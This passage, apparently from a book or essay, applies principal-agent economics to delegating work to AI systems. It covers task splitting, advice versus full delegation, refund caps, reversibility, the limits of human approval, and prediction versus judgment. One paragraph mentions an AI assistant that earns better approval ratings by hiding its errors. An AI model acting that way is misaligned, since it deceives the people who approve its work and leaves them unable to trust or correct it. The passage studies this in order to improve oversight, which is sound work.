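A principal can delegate part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who divides many small tasks between two equally able workers. If the two should put in different amounts of total effort, one should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the tasks that are easiest to measure. The employer can then reward the measurable tasks strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. In the earlier school example, with a perfectly accurate test, giving basic skills to a separate teacher would raise the best bonus from 0.5 to 1, because drill would no longer tire the teacher who leads the discussions.

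They also find that two workers should never share responsibility for a task, because each would then bear the risk of the same unreliable measure. An AI has no income at risk, so this result is not a reason to avoid having a person and an AI work on the same task.

A garage could apply the first result by letting an AI system order parts and schedule jobs, tasks that are easy to score, while a mechanic on a fixed salary decides what needs replacing. Similarly, in the hiring experiment described earlier, AI interviewers collected evidence and human recruiters made the decisions.

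Some jobs can't be divided this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a factory worker paid by the piece, who can always work faster by taking less care, so an employer can't assign quantity to one person and quality to another. Driving is similar, since every turn of the wheel affects both the journey time and the drivers nearby. Even the two teachers compete for the students' time. One can test a split by imagining that the system does its part as badly as the score allows, and asking whether someone else could still do the rest well. If an AI system schedules a repair for an awkward hour, the mechanic can still diagnose the fault just as well, but if it writes working code that nobody can read, a programmer may have to rewrite it.

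*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule for AI agents that pass work to one another. An agent should delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent should keep dividing the task until each piece suits an available check, such as an automatic test. This rule would prevent much careless delegation, but some qualities belong only to the whole. A biographer can get every date and quotation right and still misjudge the subject, and dividing the work further would not reveal the error. The paper doesn't test the rule, so we don't know how much real work could be delegated under it.

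### From advice to full delegation

The principal also chooses how much freedom to allow. Four common arrangements differ in what somebody has to be able to see.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends, and a person decides and acts | Enough about the case to know when to disagree |
| Action with approval | Prepares an action and waits for permission | Whatever is wrong with that action, before it happens |
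| Action within limits | Acts freely inside fixed bounds | Whether it has crossed a bound |
| Full delegation | Chooses and acts alone | Results over many cases, well enough to compare with the alternative |

The demands on the observer don't rise steadily from the options on the list that seem safest to those that seem riskiest. Advice and approval require someone to judge individual cases, which may be harder than judging an average. A passenger can't tell whether a particular lane change was wise, but she can learn a lot about whether to get in from the injury record of a whole fleet. If the advisor is much better informed than the person it advises, that person may also end up following its advice every time, which amounts to full delegation.

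Limits need the least observation, because they cap the harm without anyone having to recognise it. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent grant up to 20 refunds a day, of at most $50 each. Even if nobody can tell which customers deserve a refund, the shop can lose at most $1,000 a day in refunds. Fudenberg and Liang use the same idea when they limit the share of patients a report can affect. But a cap works only on things that can be counted, so the refund limit doesn't prevent the agent from being rude to customers.

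Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should sometimes forbid the more valuable of two personal activities and allow the other. Suppose an hour of a worker's main job is worth $10 to her employer, who pays her $5 of it, and she can also spend working hours on two activities of her own. The first is worth $15 to her for one hour and nothing after that. The second is worth $20 to her for the first hour and $6 for each of the next three. She spends one hour on the first activity, which creates $15 of value and displaces $10 of work. She spends four hours on the second, because even $6 an hour is more than her pay, and this creates $38 of value but displaces $40 of work. The employer should therefore allow the first activity and forbid the second, even though the second is worth more to her for any given amount of time.

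Whether to allow an activity depends on how much the worker will overdo it. If her pay rose to $7 an hour, she would stop the second activity after one hour, and the employer could allow it. Someone who sets limits for an AI agent has the same reason to look for both useless activities and permitted ones that the agent would overdo, such as rewriting code that already works.

The right arrangement also depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on sending an email or deleting a database than on drafting the email or flagging an entry for deletion. Reversibility partly makes up for slow measurement because people can still undo an action after they discover what was wrong with it, but it doesn't help if nobody ever discovers the fault.

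### What can a human approver add?

Having a person approve each action is many people's first answer to the risks of delegation, but it offers little protection against unnecessary actions when that person can't check whether they are needed. For example, a mechanic may phone a car's owner for approval to replace a suspension arm. She can refuse if the price is too high, but she can't see whether the old arm is worn, so she may approve a repair the car doesn't need.

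Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty. An approver can see the fault in 60 of these but not in the other 40. Suppose she blocks 54 of the 60 visible faults and approves everything else. Then 46 of the 946 actions she approves are faulty, so her review cuts the fault rate from 10% to about 5%. If all 100 faults were hidden, she would approve every action and the rate would stay at 10%. Refusing one action in twenty at random would not, on average, lower the rate among those she approved.

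Training on approval can move a system from the first situation towards the second, as with the earlier software assistant that earns better ratings by hiding its errors. The approver will notice that she is refusing fewer actions, but she would see the same thing if the system were getting better.

Approval takes a lot of attention, too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that checking long chains of reasoning and switching between tasks makes it harder for people to catch errors, and that nobody should give a supervisor more agents than she can oversee without tiring. An expert who spends half a minute on each of 400 actions could use the same 200 minutes to examine ten of them for 20 minutes each. If a tenth of the actions have a fault that a quick check would miss but a long examination would reveal, the ten examinations have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. But the other 390 actions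 would go ahead unexamined, so checking only a sample makes sense mainly when mistakes are small or reversible.

An approver is still valuable when she knows something that the system doesn't. For example, the car's owner may be planning to sell it next week. She can also stop obvious absurdities, such as the 500 gallons of vinegar in Dantzig's diet. But she can't check qualities she can't see, so a company that treats her approval as evidence of those qualities is relying on a proxy.

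### Who decides what matters?

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction, which uses known information to estimate something unknown, and judgment, which means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. They argue that advances in AI greatly lower the cost of prediction. They assume that only people can judge, so they expect people to keep that part of the work.

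A bank that checks card payments needs to know both the chance of fraud and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs it $500 and refusing a genuine one costs $20 in lost business. It should then refuse any payment with more than a 3.8% chance of fraud (20/520). If refused customers tend to close their accounts, so that refusing a genuine payment really costs $100, the threshold rises to 16.7%. The bank should refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the first case but approve it in the second. A better fraud detector can't settle which case applies, because it estimates only the chance of fraud.

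Reward models already turn a kind of judgment into prediction, so the assumption that machines can't judge now looks too strong. But if nobody has considered how a refusal affects customers, no ratings will reflect it. And Goodman argues that some standards need a commitment from people, which even a perfect prediction of their ratings wouldn't provide.

Judgment takes effort because somebody has to think through each possible situation. Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes judgment more valuable as long as judging isn't too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the effect depends largely on whether better prediction lets people automate the decisions. A bank can work out its two costs once and let a machine apply the resulting threshold to millions of payments. The parents deciding whether their son should have a breathing tube couldn't set a threshold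 in advance, because most of the decision was working out what they wanted for him.
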